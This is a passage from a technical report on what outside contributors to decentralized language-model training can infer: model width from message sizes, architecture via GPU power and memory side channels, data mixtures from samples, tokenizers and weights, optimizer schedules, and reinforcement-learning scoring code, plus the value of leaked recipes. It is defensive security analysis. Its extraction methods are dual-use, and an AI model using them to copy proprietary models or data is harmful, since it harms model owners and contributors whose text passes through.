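This calculation no longer gives the model's width when messages are compressed. Pluralis's method reduces the message about 100-fold, to roughly 0.67 megabytes, and the same division then gives 41, the number of values sent per token. That number isn't closely tied to the model's width. Avraham and colleagues used 40 values for a model 2,048 wide and about 51 for Pluralis-8B, which was 5,120 wide. An outsider who applied the smaller model's ratio of width to values sent would estimate a width of about 2,600 for Pluralis-8B, roughly half the true figure.

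The contributor can see the model's width despite the compression, because their machine has to expand the 51 values to 5,120 before running the first layer, and the weight matrices it holds have matching dimensions.

An outsider can also estimate a model's width from other transfers. In the 7.5-billion-parameter run, a joining machine downloaded 2.4 gigabytes for each layer. This is consistent with 12 bytes per weight, with four for the weight itself and eight for two running averages kept by the optimizer. At that size, each layer has about 200 million weights. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the width is roughly √(200,000,000 ÷ 12), or 4,082. That is within 1% of the 4,096 in Snewin's example.

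This estimate also depends on guesses. If the stage had two layers and the outsider assumed one, the estimated width would be about 41% too high. An owner could also disguise the download's size by adding meaningless data, which would add little traffic because each machine downloads its starting weights only once per visit. Padding every activation message, however, would use up the bandwidth that compression was meant to save.

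The newer design, in which workers send activations straight to the next stage, may reveal more to someone who can watch many connections. Such an observer could follow the traffic from machine to machine and count the stages. When trainers relay everything, a worker's activations travel only to and from trainers.

### Compiled and obfuscated clients

An owner could send contributors compiled machine code instead of source code, remove descriptive names and merge several operations into one. This would slow down contributors trying to understand an unusual layer but hide little about an ordinary one, because their machines still have to store matrices of particular sizes and multiply them in a particular order.

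*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents a more thorough disguise for models that answer queries on rented hardware. AI software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of a graphics card's memory can reveal matrix shapes and the boundaries between layers. CloakLM shuffles the weights, scatters them across physical memory and limits how fast data can leave the card. The paper reports close to normal speed on Llama and Qwen models.

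But CloakLM assumes that the model's owner controls the operating system and that the attacker gets only raw memory or intercepted data. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can read the memory map or change the computation "can defeat any software-only layout defense". A contributor to a distributed run owns the whole machine and can do both. Jain and colleagues aim to make copying harder rather than impossible, and leave defences for training to future work.

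Pluralis's check for an unmodified client doesn't stop contributors from learning about the architecture, because they can study the approved code without changing it. They can also run the same layers on test inputs outside the network and check whether their own version produces the same outputs.

Disguising the dimensions themselves would add a lot of computation. If an owner padded a model 4,096 wide to look 5,120 wide, the largest matrix multiplications would take about 56% more work, because both sides of most matrices would grow by a quarter. The activations would still vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, even if a random rotation mixed the padding with the real values, and a contributor with enough activations could count those directions.

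With obfuscation, contributors also have to run code they can't inspect, written by someone they may not know. It seems most useful for delaying people who would otherwise copy a new kind of layer straight from the source code. If a contributor's machine doesn't have to run some part of the model, leaving that part out of the client is easier and safer than disguising it.

### Measurements of hardware side channels

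A side channel is a trace that a computation leaves in timing, power use, temperature or memory activity. Contributors who own their machines rarely need one, because they can inspect the software directly. Side channels are more useful to other people with access to the hardware, such as another customer using the same GPU. Pluralis Research says its runs include machines from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces, so a contributor may not be the only person with access to the machine.

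Older attacks recovered the structure of image-recognition networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes one in which the attacker ran small programs on the same graphics card as the victim's network. The attacker trained models to recognize layer types and settings from timing patterns, then used common design rules to correct the models' mistakes. The attack reconstructed ZFNet (2013) and VGG16 (2014) with high precision. It relied on Nvidia's profiling tools, which newer cards often disable or reserve for administrators. That restriction may stop another customer sharing the card, but contributors usually administer their own machines.

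In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on transformers that uses power and temperature readings available to ordinary users. The attacker has one part of a shared graphics card while the victim runs a model on another. Dividing the card separates the two users' memory and computation, but the power and temperature sensors still measure the whole card. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model, at seven readings per second, and trained a small neural network to classify the traces.

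| What the attack identified | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads, custom models | Four head counts across nine models | 100% |
| Number of layers, custom models | Two to four, once the number of heads was known | 96–100% |
| Family of public language models | Four families across eight models | 89% on average |
| Version of T5 | Four | 100% |
| Version of Meta's translation model | Two | 100% |
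| Family of public vision models | Four families across eight models | 85% on average |

The attack still identified the language model's family 89% of the time when another program was running on the same card. It distinguished versions of Meta's model with 92% accuracy and versions of T5 with 87% accuracy.

These results show that an attacker could use power and temperature readings to identify a model from a short list, but not to work out the design of an unfamiliar model. The classifier had already seen traces from every model in the test, and some of the models were very different in size. The largest public language models tested had about 3 billion weights, and all the models were answering queries rather than training. In a pipeline, the card would run only one stage, so its power use would reflect that stage rather than the whole model. Nvidia responded to Chaudhuri and colleagues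 by recommending that customers disable these readings for security-sensitive work.

Mixture-of-experts models leave additional traces because different tokens activate different experts. *MoEcho* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V2 Lite to show how processor caches, memory activity and performance counters can reveal how much work each expert receives and in what order the experts run. It focuses mainly on users' privacy, since the choice of experts depends on the text, but the same traces could help an attacker work out how a model routes tokens.

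Someone with physical access to the hardware can learn far more. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack called Hermes, which reconstructed neural networks exactly by recording data travelling between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. The attacker needed a device on that connection, which is hard to install in a guarded data centre but not in a contributor's home.

None of these experiments recovered a transformer's architecture during training over the internet. A run owner should probably worry more about the client software than about side channels, because the software gives contributors more accurate information with much less effort.

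### What users can already learn from a public interface

A contributor's knowledge is worth less if anyone who pays to use the finished model can learn the same facts. The clearest example is the model's width, the number of values in its final activation. The output matrix turns that activation into a score for every vocabulary entry. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary had five words, each prediction would produce five scores, but every list of scores would be a combination of the same two underlying lists, however many predictions the model made. An observer could count those underlying lists to find the width.

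The same reasoning applies to large models such as Covenant-72B, which gives 262,144 scores for each prediction, but these vary in only 8,192 independent ways. An interface that provides enough information about the scores therefore reveals the model's width, though one that returns only text reveals much less. Long and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues that used a limited number of queries to recover a model's output matrix, which has the width as one of its dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same work as an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT.

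Users can often learn the maximum text length and something about the tokenizer, because providers publish length limits and charge by the token. A contributor at a middle stage might not know either. But beyond what users can learn, the contributor can determine the feed-forward width, the arrangement of heads, the normalization, the position encoding and any expert routing, and can estimate the depth well.

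For a conventional model, even these details may have little value. Covenant-72B has the same number of layers, width, feed-forward width and numbers of heads as Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose design is public. A competitor who guessed that Covenant-72B used Llama's dimensions would have been right without joining the run.

If the design is new, contributors learn details that outsiders can't easily find out, because there is no public model to copy and a query interface reveals little about how the layers work. Contributors learn these details during training, before the finished model has any users, so they have time to copy the design. Knowing the design also helps them choose a matching decoder for activation inversion while private text is still passing through their machines.

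## How contributors can learn the data mixture, curriculum and optimizer settings

Outsiders usually find a training recipe harder to guess than the dimensions of a conventional model. But a contributor who can read a small part of the training text can estimate the whole data mixture, and a contributor's machine needs most of the optimizer's settings if it trains the model.

### Estimating the mixture from a sample

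A contributor can estimate a data mixture the way a pollster estimates public opinion. Suppose a fraction p of the training sequences is code, and a contributor sees n sequences drawn at random. In 95% of cases, the share of code in that sample will differ from p by no more than about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In one round of Covenant-72B, a peer trained on 5,760 sequences. If 15% of the text was code, the 95% margin of error on the peer's estimate of that share would be 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 5,760) = 0.0092, or about 0.9 percentage points. A single step of 192 sequences would give a margin of about 5 percentage points.

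The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so an owner who limits each contributor to 1% of the text withholds 99% of the documents from that contributor but hardly protects the mixture. Rare sources are better protected. A source that supplies one sequence in 10,000 has only a 44% chance of appearing in a round, and a contributor would need many rounds to estimate its share.

The formula assumes independent random draws, and clustering breaks that assumption. If sequences arrive in clusters of m, and sequences in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

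n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent sequences. For example, if every cluster contains ten sequences from a single source, ρ is 1 and the 5,760 sequences are worth 576. The margin for code rises to 2.9 points. If each file holds only one source, a contributor who reads 20 files has just 20 independent observations, and the margin is about 16 points however long the files are. Sorting shards by source would therefore hide the mixture from someone who stays briefly. Owners have a good reason to shuffle anyway, because long stretches of one kind of text can make training less stable.

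Covenant-72B's software picked each peer's samples from whichever shard was open, so a peer could learn about that shard from one round's samples, but about the whole dataset only if the shards were alike. During the annealing phase, peers apparently held the entire shard and could have counted its contents without sampling.

A contributor also has to sort the sequences into categories, because shards may not be labeled. If 15% of the sequences are code, a classifier that misses 5% of the code and mistakes 5% of everything else for code would label 18.5% of them as code. A contributor who has measured those error rates on public text can recover the true share by calculating (0.185 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.15. Code and mathematics are relatively easy to identify, but a contributor might struggle to tell the synthetic web text in Covenant-72B's annealing data from the ordinary web text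 beside it.

Contributors running the middle stages of a pipeline don't need readable text to estimate the mixture. A classifier that worked from activations and mislabelled 20% of code and 20% of non-code could still estimate the code share to within about 2 percentage points from 5,760 sequences, provided the contributor knew its error rates. Even the punctuation signal that Politis and Pappas found in disguised activations might be enough for such a classifier. A defence that stops activation inversion could therefore still let contributors estimate the mixture.

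### How dated samples expose the curriculum

A contributor who records when each sample arrived can repeat the estimate for every round and see how the mixture changes. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, the training text switched from web pages to the annealing blend, which was 15% code. If 2% of the web text was code, a contributor would have seen about 115 code sequences per round before the switch and 864 after it. The change would have been obvious within one round, or about 21 minutes.

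The dates are essential for spotting the annealing phase, because its blend made up only 1.3% of all the training tokens and its code was about 0.2% of the total. Someone with a large random sample of the whole run but no dates would find a little extra code among the web pages and could easily miss the phase. But a peer that joined for only the last 90 rounds, about 32 hours, could have estimated the share of each easily recognized kind of data in the blend.

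Gradual changes take longer to detect. When a contributor compares two rounds, the margin of error for the difference in code share is about 1.3 percentage points. Pooling 50 rounds narrows the margin for the average share to about 0.13 points, and classifier mistakes then probably matter more than sampling error.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models trained on up to six successive data mixes. Web text made up 70–80% of the early mixes, and later ones replaced much of it with higher-quality sources, instructions and synthetic text. The final phase covered 100 billion tokens, with 20% instruction data. If such a run were distributed, a contributor would learn the mix for each phase they took part in, and could reconstruct the whole sequence by staying throughout.

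Contributors can also learn from repeated text how heavily the owner upsamples a source. Nous Research planned five passes over code for Consilience, which raised code from about 1% of the distinct text to about 5% of the training tokens. If data were assigned at random, an operator who did a tenth of the work would see about 8% of the code at least twice. The plan included only one pass over the web text, so finding duplicates only in the code would show that the owner had upsampled it.

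Contributors may also hear about a curriculum before it starts. In an early progress report on Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it might switch from the main dataset to custom data mixtures near the end of training. An owner who wanted to keep the curriculum secret would not announce it, but people who run the client would still see the data change.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Someone who has seen none of the training text can infer a data mixture from a tokenizer. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer stores an ordered list of these merges, which shows which pair was most common at each step.

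In an invented example, "t" followed by "h" occurs 20 times per thousand bytes of English and 5 times per thousand bytes of code. A semicolon followed by a new line never occurs in the English and occurs 25 times per thousand bytes of code. If a is the share of code and the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 20(1 − a) + 5a must be at least 25a, so a is at most 50%. Every merge adds comparisons with all the pairs that the tokenizer did not merge at that step, and together these comparisons narrow the possible mixtures.

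Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned these comparisons into a linear program, a standard method for solving many inequalities at once. For the pair m that the tokenizer merged at a given step, and every other pair q,

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(q)

where αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in sample text from that category after all the earlier merges. The sample text is not the text that trained the tokenizer, so a few inequalities will fail by chance. The program therefore chooses the shares that violate them least.

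The researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture, using 10 gigabytes of text with known shares, and took up to 1 gigabyte of sample text per category. Converted from their average log error to percentage points, the typical errors were:

| Categories in the mixture | Typical error | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 points | 20 points |
| 112 natural languages | 0.01 points | 1.2 points |
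| 5 programming languages | 0.06 points | 20 points |
| Web text, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 points | 20 points |

Languages have different vocabularies, so they are easier to separate than English books and English web pages, which share most of their words. The method also needs sample text that resembles the tokenizer's training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages but used Wikipedia for the samples, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

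The method estimated that 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the text for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. The model's own training data may have a different mixture. For the first Llama model, the method estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's training text, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture.

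Contributors also can't learn the curriculum from a tokenizer, because the owner finishes the tokenizer before training starts. Many owners use someone else's tokenizer. Covenant-72B, for example, used Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, whose merges reflect Google's choices. Even when an owner trains its own, contributors have little advantage over the public, because companies often publish tokenizers so that customers can estimate prices. Contributors who can read shards are better off sampling them than analyzing the tokenizer.

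### Estimating the mixture from weights

Contributors who hold the full model can also look for evidence of the mixture in its weights, which could matter when participants train on private text that others can't read. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the mixture used for fine-tuning from only the weights before and after it. They took sample text from each category, computed the direction in which training on it would move the weights, and measured how closely this matched the direction the weights had actually moved. They repeated the measurement at 15 points on a path between the two sets of weights, then trained a small network to convert the results into each category's share of the mixture.

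The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares for every category gave an error of 15.4 points, so the GPT-2 result is only modestly better. Both models were small, each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, and the attacker could draw sample text from the same source as the training data. A data-parallel contributor also has the real intermediate weights, but they don't seem to help with this method. Using them instead of the artificial path increased the error to 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2.

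*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a network to predict the shares of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia in a model's training data from the model's weights. The models have 90,000 to 150,000 parameters. The network has to learn from many models with known mixtures, and training that many models the size of Covenant-72B would be extremely expensive.

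Users of a finished model may also be able to estimate the mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that estimates it from the kinds of text a model generates and a formula for how the model's loss depends on the mixture. A contributor who can read the training text can measure the mixture much more directly, and can do so before the model is released.

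### The settings that a training machine needs

A machine that runs the optimizer needs its settings. AdamW changes the weights θ at each step by

θ ← θ − η(m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε) + λθ)

where m̂ and v̂ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, η is again the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A contributor can't do this calculation without the numbers.

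| Setting | Covenant-72B | Could the owner's server handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Rises for 1,500 steps to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, then falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Only if contributors stop running the optimizer |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | Only if contributors stop running the optimizer |
| Running averages | Keep 90% and 95% of the old value at each step | Only if contributors stop running the optimizer |
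| Batch size per peer | 192 sequences | No |
| Local steps per round | 30 | No |
| Compression | 64 values in 4,096, at 2 bits each | No |
| Error feedback | Keeps 95% of what the peer did not send | No |
| Outer learning rate, which scales the pooled update | 1, later 0.65 | Yes |

Many runs also clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a maximum size. A contributor that takes local steps has to clip its own gradients, so it learns that maximum.

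Contributors need the optimizer's settings because they run AdamW locally for multiple steps between communication rounds, which makes training practical over home and office connections. Moving AdamW to a central server would mean sending gradients after every step. In Covenant-72B, 30 local steps took 20 minutes, or 40 seconds each, and communication took about 70 seconds per round. With that much communication after every step, the run would take about 2.6 times as long.

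An owner can still avoid sending the whole schedule in advance. A client could receive only the learning rates for the next round, which would keep a brief visitor from learning the rest. But Covenant-72B's main schedule followed a cosine curve after its initial warmup:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt ÷ T))

Here t is the number of steps since the warmup and T is the planned length of the decline. A contributor who knows the highest and lowest rates can calculate T from the current rate. For example, at a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ the decline is half over. A contributor who doesn't know those limits could fit the curve to rates from several rounds. Contributors can therefore use the learning rate to estimate when the owner plans to finish.

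Where the schedule is stored also affects who can read it. Nous Research keeps each Psyche run's metadata in a program on the Solana blockchain, and outsiders can read anything the owner stores there unencrypted.

### Inferring settings from successive weights

Contributors can sometimes work out a setting that is kept on the server, such as the outer learning rate. If θ is the weights before a round, θ′ is the weights after it, Δ is the pooled update and α is the outer learning rate, then θ′ = θ − αΔ. A contributor who can calculate Δ can find α by dividing the drop in any one weight by Δ for that weight. For example, if Δ is 0.004 for some weight and that weight falls by 0.0026, α is 0.65. The ratio is the same for every weight, apart from rounding, so the contributor can check the answer against billions of other weights.

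An owner could hide the individual updates and send back only the new weights. The contributor would then see the product αΔ and couldn't separate α from Δ. But a sudden cut in α from 1 to 0.65 would shrink the change in the weights by 35% from one round to the next, and an attentive contributor would probably notice.

Contributors may also be able to infer AdamW's learning rate, η, from changes in the weights. On the first step, each running average reflects only the current gradient, so m̂ ÷ √v̂ is either 1 or −1 and nearly every weight moves by almost exactly η. On later steps, a contributor who knew all the gradients could try different settings until one reproduced the new weights.

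Unused vocabulary entries provide another clue about the optimizer settings. If a token never appears in the training text and the input embeddings have their own table, that token's embedding has a gradient of zero and only weight decay changes it. Each step multiplies the embedding by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. At Covenant-72B's peak learning rate, this factor is 1 − 0.000012, so 30 steps would shrink the embedding by 0.036%. Weights stored in four bytes can record that change, but a common two-byte format is too coarse. A contributor could learn only the product of η and λ this way, and the method fails if the owner exempts embeddings from decay. Compressing updates as heavily as Covenant-72B did would also obscure the change. No published study appears to have measured how well a contributor could infer optimizer settings this way in a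 large run.

### Corrections made during the run

Contributors also see when the owner departs from the plan. About 80,000 local steps into training Covenant-72B, fewer peers were taking part than planned, so the run needed more steps to reach its token target. Lidin and colleagues therefore held AdamW's learning rate constant for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or almost a week) before resuming the decline, and every peer had to follow the new schedule.

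The outer learning rate was cut from 1 later, at about 110,000 local steps. Each peer applied the pooled update to its own copy of the model, so it needed the new value to keep its copy from diverging from the others.

A data-parallel contributor's machine computes the loss at every step, so the contributor would have seen the loss level off, the outer rate change, and the loss start to improve again. Seeing that sequence is more useful than knowing only the number 0.65. A contributor in the middle of a pipeline would also receive changes to its optimizer settings, but it doesn't compute the loss and might not know whether they helped.

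### Prompts, environments and scoring code in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many owners use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores. LMSYS (2026), describing its Miles training software, presents this process as a repeating loop. The model generates rollouts, which are its answers and any steps it took to reach them. A trainer uses the scored rollouts to adjust the weights, then sends the new weights to the machines that generate the next batch. For tasks with several steps, the model acts inside an environment, a program that carries out its actions and produces the reward.

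Generating rollouts suits outside contributors because their machines don't have to exchange gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion weights by letting anyone contribute machines to generate rollouts, while a trusted cluster updated the weights. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster.

Under this division, contributors could see the tasks but not the optimizer. The dataset had 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. A seed based on the contributor's address, the training step and the contributor's number of submissions determined which problems each contributor received. The contributor's machine ran the model's code against unit tests and reported the rewards, so it needed the tests, the scoring code and presumably the reference answers for mathematics. The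 formula for estimating a data mixture also applies to tasks, so after receiving 1,000 randomly chosen problems, a contributor could estimate the 9% share of programming problems to within about 1.8 percentage points.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the answer missed a target length. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Even if the scoring code had been hidden, contributors could have learned that the model was being trained to meet a target length, because each prompt included the number of tokens to think for. The main run used five target lengths, and a contributor who read 40 prompts would almost certainly have seen all five.

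The learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the limits on how far one answer could move the model, and the gradient clipping limit of 0.1 stayed on the trusted cluster. Contributors received successive versions of the weights, but these would have revealed little about the learning rate. The team sent about 62 gigabytes for 32 billion weights, or two bytes each. In the two-byte format that contributors' machines used, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Eight optimizer steps at that learning rate would typically move a weight by no more than 0.0000024, about 4% of that gap, so most weights near 0.01 would appear unchanged. The proportion that did change might still give a rough idea of the step size.

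In *ECHO-2* (2026), outside machines send back rollouts with rewards already attached, and a central learner does the training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes Grail, a platform built by Covenant AI that also kept training on a central machine, while contributors generated rollouts and validators checked and scored them. According to Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a validator had to confirm both that a rollout came from the right model and that it was useful for training. Validators therefore needed to know something about how the owner judged answers.

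Grail's contributors could also follow its curriculum. According to *Miner Setup*, Grail's guide for contributors, the trainer published the active environment with each version of the model, and contributors' software picked it up automatically. Anyone who saved those announcements would have had a dated list of environments. The environments were public mathematics and programming benchmarks, so Grail lost nothing by announcing them. The website Own Your Mind reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network that hosted Grail, in April 2026.

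Contributors see the most when they also train the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a decentralized form of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt by giving each an advantage of (r − μ) ÷ σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every node calculates these values itself, so it needs the prompts, the reference answers or unit tests, and the reward function. Even if nodes start with different prompts, each node sees all of them, because the nodes then share their prompts and answers with one another.

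An owner can keep the environment on its own machines by putting a relay between it and the model. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes such a relay, called a rollout proxy, which takes ordinary requests from the environment and records the tokens and their probabilities for training. The paper uses the proxy to simplify the software, but the same design would also let outside machines run the model without receiving the scoring code.

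| Design | What outside machines receive | What can stay with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | The full model, prompts, unit tests and scoring code | Optimizer settings and weight updates |
| ECHO-2 | The full model, prompts and what they need to assign rewards | Optimizer settings and weight updates |
| Grail | The full model and the current environment | Optimizer settings, weight updates and future environments |
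| Decentralized GRPO | The model, prompts, answers or tests, scoring code and optimizer settings | Very little |
| Rollout proxy with outside machines running the model | The model and every request sent to it | The environment, scoring code and training |

Even with a proxy, contributors would see the prompts. If the model uses tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, its requests normally include the tools' definitions and results. A contributor could also estimate the number of answers per group by counting how often a prompt repeats.

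None of the working systems in the table hides the weights from the machines that generate rollouts. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that every such machine in INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 receives the full model. An owner who wants to hide the weights would have to generate rollouts through a pipeline or on its own hardware.

Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, a guide to the company's hosted training service, shows how much of a reinforcement learning recipe one settings file can contain. The file can list the environments and each one's share of training, the number of rollouts per task, the learning rate, and filters that discard repetitive or meaningless answers. It also selects the task data, rewards, tools and the program that connects the model to them. A contributor who only generates rollouts doesn't need most of these settings, so an owner should avoid sending the whole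 file.

### What contributors don't see

Contributors work with the data and settings that the owner chose, and normally don't see the alternatives. In the INTELLECT-2 project, for example, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a smaller model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, and its rewards barely improved. When they removed problems that the model solved in more than half of its attempts or in fewer than one in eight, the rewards rose significantly. For the main run, they used the smaller model to filter the data beforehand. Contributors received the remaining problems, but not the rejected ones, the cut-offs or the comparison that justified the filtering.

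If the raw data came from a public web crawl, a contributor might be able to imitate the owner's filter by training a classifier to distinguish pages in the shards from random pages in the crawl. The classifier would roughly approximate the owner's preferences, but it wouldn't reveal the filtering code or the reasons behind it. Imitation is harder when the raw data is private, because the contributor has no rejected pages to compare with the shards.

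A peer could read the synthetic web text in Covenant-72B's annealing data, but such text doesn't normally include the prompt used to generate it, and the peer couldn't see any drafts that the text's creators discarded.

Contributors usually can't see the experiments behind a mixture either. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes how developers avoid costly trial and error by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict a good mixture for the large one. A contributor to the final run can measure the chosen mixture precisely but still not know whether 10% code would have worked as well as 15%, which makes the recipe harder to adapt to a different model or dataset.

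People can learn things from failed runs that they wouldn't learn from a successful one. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a standard tool for speeding up the software made training collapse, so they turned it off. In their test runs, they also found a warning sign that training would soon collapse, which was that the randomness of the model's answers fell and then began to rise. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point delayed the collapse but slowed learning. Contributors who only generated answers for the final run would have had little chance of learning this if the team had not published it.

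An owner can also run whole training stages privately. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B into a chat model offline, using about 14.8 billion tokens, so peers could not learn about that data or its schedule by taking part in pretraining.

Some owners experiment during the main run instead. *Gaperon*'s developers had limited computing power, so they changed the mixture during training and measured the effect of each change. If outside contributors had done that training, they would have seen several of the experiments. Nous Research planned to use Psyche for a series of public experiments on data mixtures and optimizer settings, in which contributors could see the rejected options as well as the chosen ones.

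## What a competitor gains from leaked data and recipes

A rival who obtains the filtered text, data mixture and optimizer settings from a contributor still has to train a model, and benefits only if they make its training cheaper, quicker or better. An algorithmic secret is unpublished know-how that has this effect. Its value depends on how much compute, research and time it saves a particular rival.

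*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the broader term "algorithmic insights", which includes methods of cleaning and selecting data but not the datasets themselves. This distinction is less clear when training text leaks, because a rival can train on the leaked shards and benefit from the owner's filtering without knowing how the text was chosen.

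### The value of a method that needs a third less compute

If a rival's current methods need compute C to reach some level of quality, and a new method needs only C ÷ f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. A method that needs a third less compute has a gain of 1.5. It saves C(1 − 1/f) on one run, and its total value to the rival is roughly

V = Σ Cₖ(1 − 1/fₖ) + R − B

The sum covers the runs the rival makes before it would have found the method anyway. Cₖ is the cost of run k with the old methods, fₖ is the gain on that run, R is the cost of the research the rival skips, and B is the cost of testing and adapting the method. The table uses invented budgets and sets R and B to zero.

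| Rival | Cost per run | Gain | Runs before it would have found the method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | $1 million | 1.5 | 2 | $0.67 million |
| Large laboratory | $100 million | 1.5 | 2 | $67 million |
| Large laboratory with overlapping methods | $100 million | 1.31 | 2 | $47 million |
| Large laboratory close to the same discovery | $100 million | 1.5 | 1 | $33 million |
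| Large laboratory with an equivalent method | $100 million | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

A rival could instead keep its budget the same and build a better model, though a gain of 1.5 wouldn't improve the model much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by 0.79. At that rate, 1.5 times as much compute adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 1.5 ≈ 0.14 to the log-odds, which would lift a score of 50% to about 53.5%.

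The gain of 1.31 in the table includes a rough allowance for overlap. Improvements often do part of the same job, so a rival that already has one gets less from another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this by testing several changes both separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but the actual total was 7.9, about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. A gain of 1.5 that shrank in the same proportion on that scale would fall to 1.31.

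The number of runs depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life, the time before other developers find the same method or a better one. They report that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the field takes about 4.7 months to make a 1.5-fold gain, which a leak of this size would give a rival at once.

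### Measured gains from data and architecture

Gundlach and colleagues started from a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They used estimates from other research for changes they couldn't test cleanly.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Common learning-rate schedules | Negligible | Experiment |
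| Activation functions and position encodings | Small | Experiment |
| Normalization and choice of optimizer | Larger, but under 2 each | Experiment |
| Tokenizers | 1.68 | Other research, highly uncertain |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 2 | Other research |
| Data selection | Up to 3 | Other research, highly uncertain |

These figures suggest that some details a contributor can learn exactly are worth very little. For example, a contributor can read the full learning-rate schedule, but switching between common schedules made almost no difference. The data may be worth the most, although the evidence for its value is among the weakest. A threefold gain would let a competitor reach the same quality with a third of the compute, and a contributor who copied the shards would have the selected text itself.

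For many of these changes, a small test seems to be a fair guide to a large run. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and found that versions with and without several post-2017 improvements got better at almost the same rate as they grew. But Covenant-72B is about 2,500 times larger than the biggest of those models, so applying the result to it is a long extrapolation.

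The gain from the transformer did grow with scale. Compared with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before 2017, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A secret of that kind would be worth far more to a rival with a large budget, even as a percentage. But researchers published both changes, so neither stayed secret for long.

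Differences between companies give another estimate of what private know-how is worth. Mertens and colleagues predicted each model's score from its training compute, release date and developer. Differences between developers accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, and differences in compute accounted for 32%. The most efficient developers got about 60 times as much from their compute as a reference group of small developers did.

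A leaked recipe wouldn't necessarily give a rival that advantage. Each developer's figure reflects the combined effect of its datasets, engineering, fine-tuning and use of teacher models, which are larger models used to train smaller ones. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to train a teacher. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. DeepSeek's estimated efficiency was 2.3 times the reference group's, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

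Private know-how mattered less among the most capable models. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models at the start and end of the period. That growth alone was enough to explain the entire rise in the top score, from 30% to 85%. Below the frontier, developers learned to do the same work with much smaller models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that fall as progress shared by the whole field.

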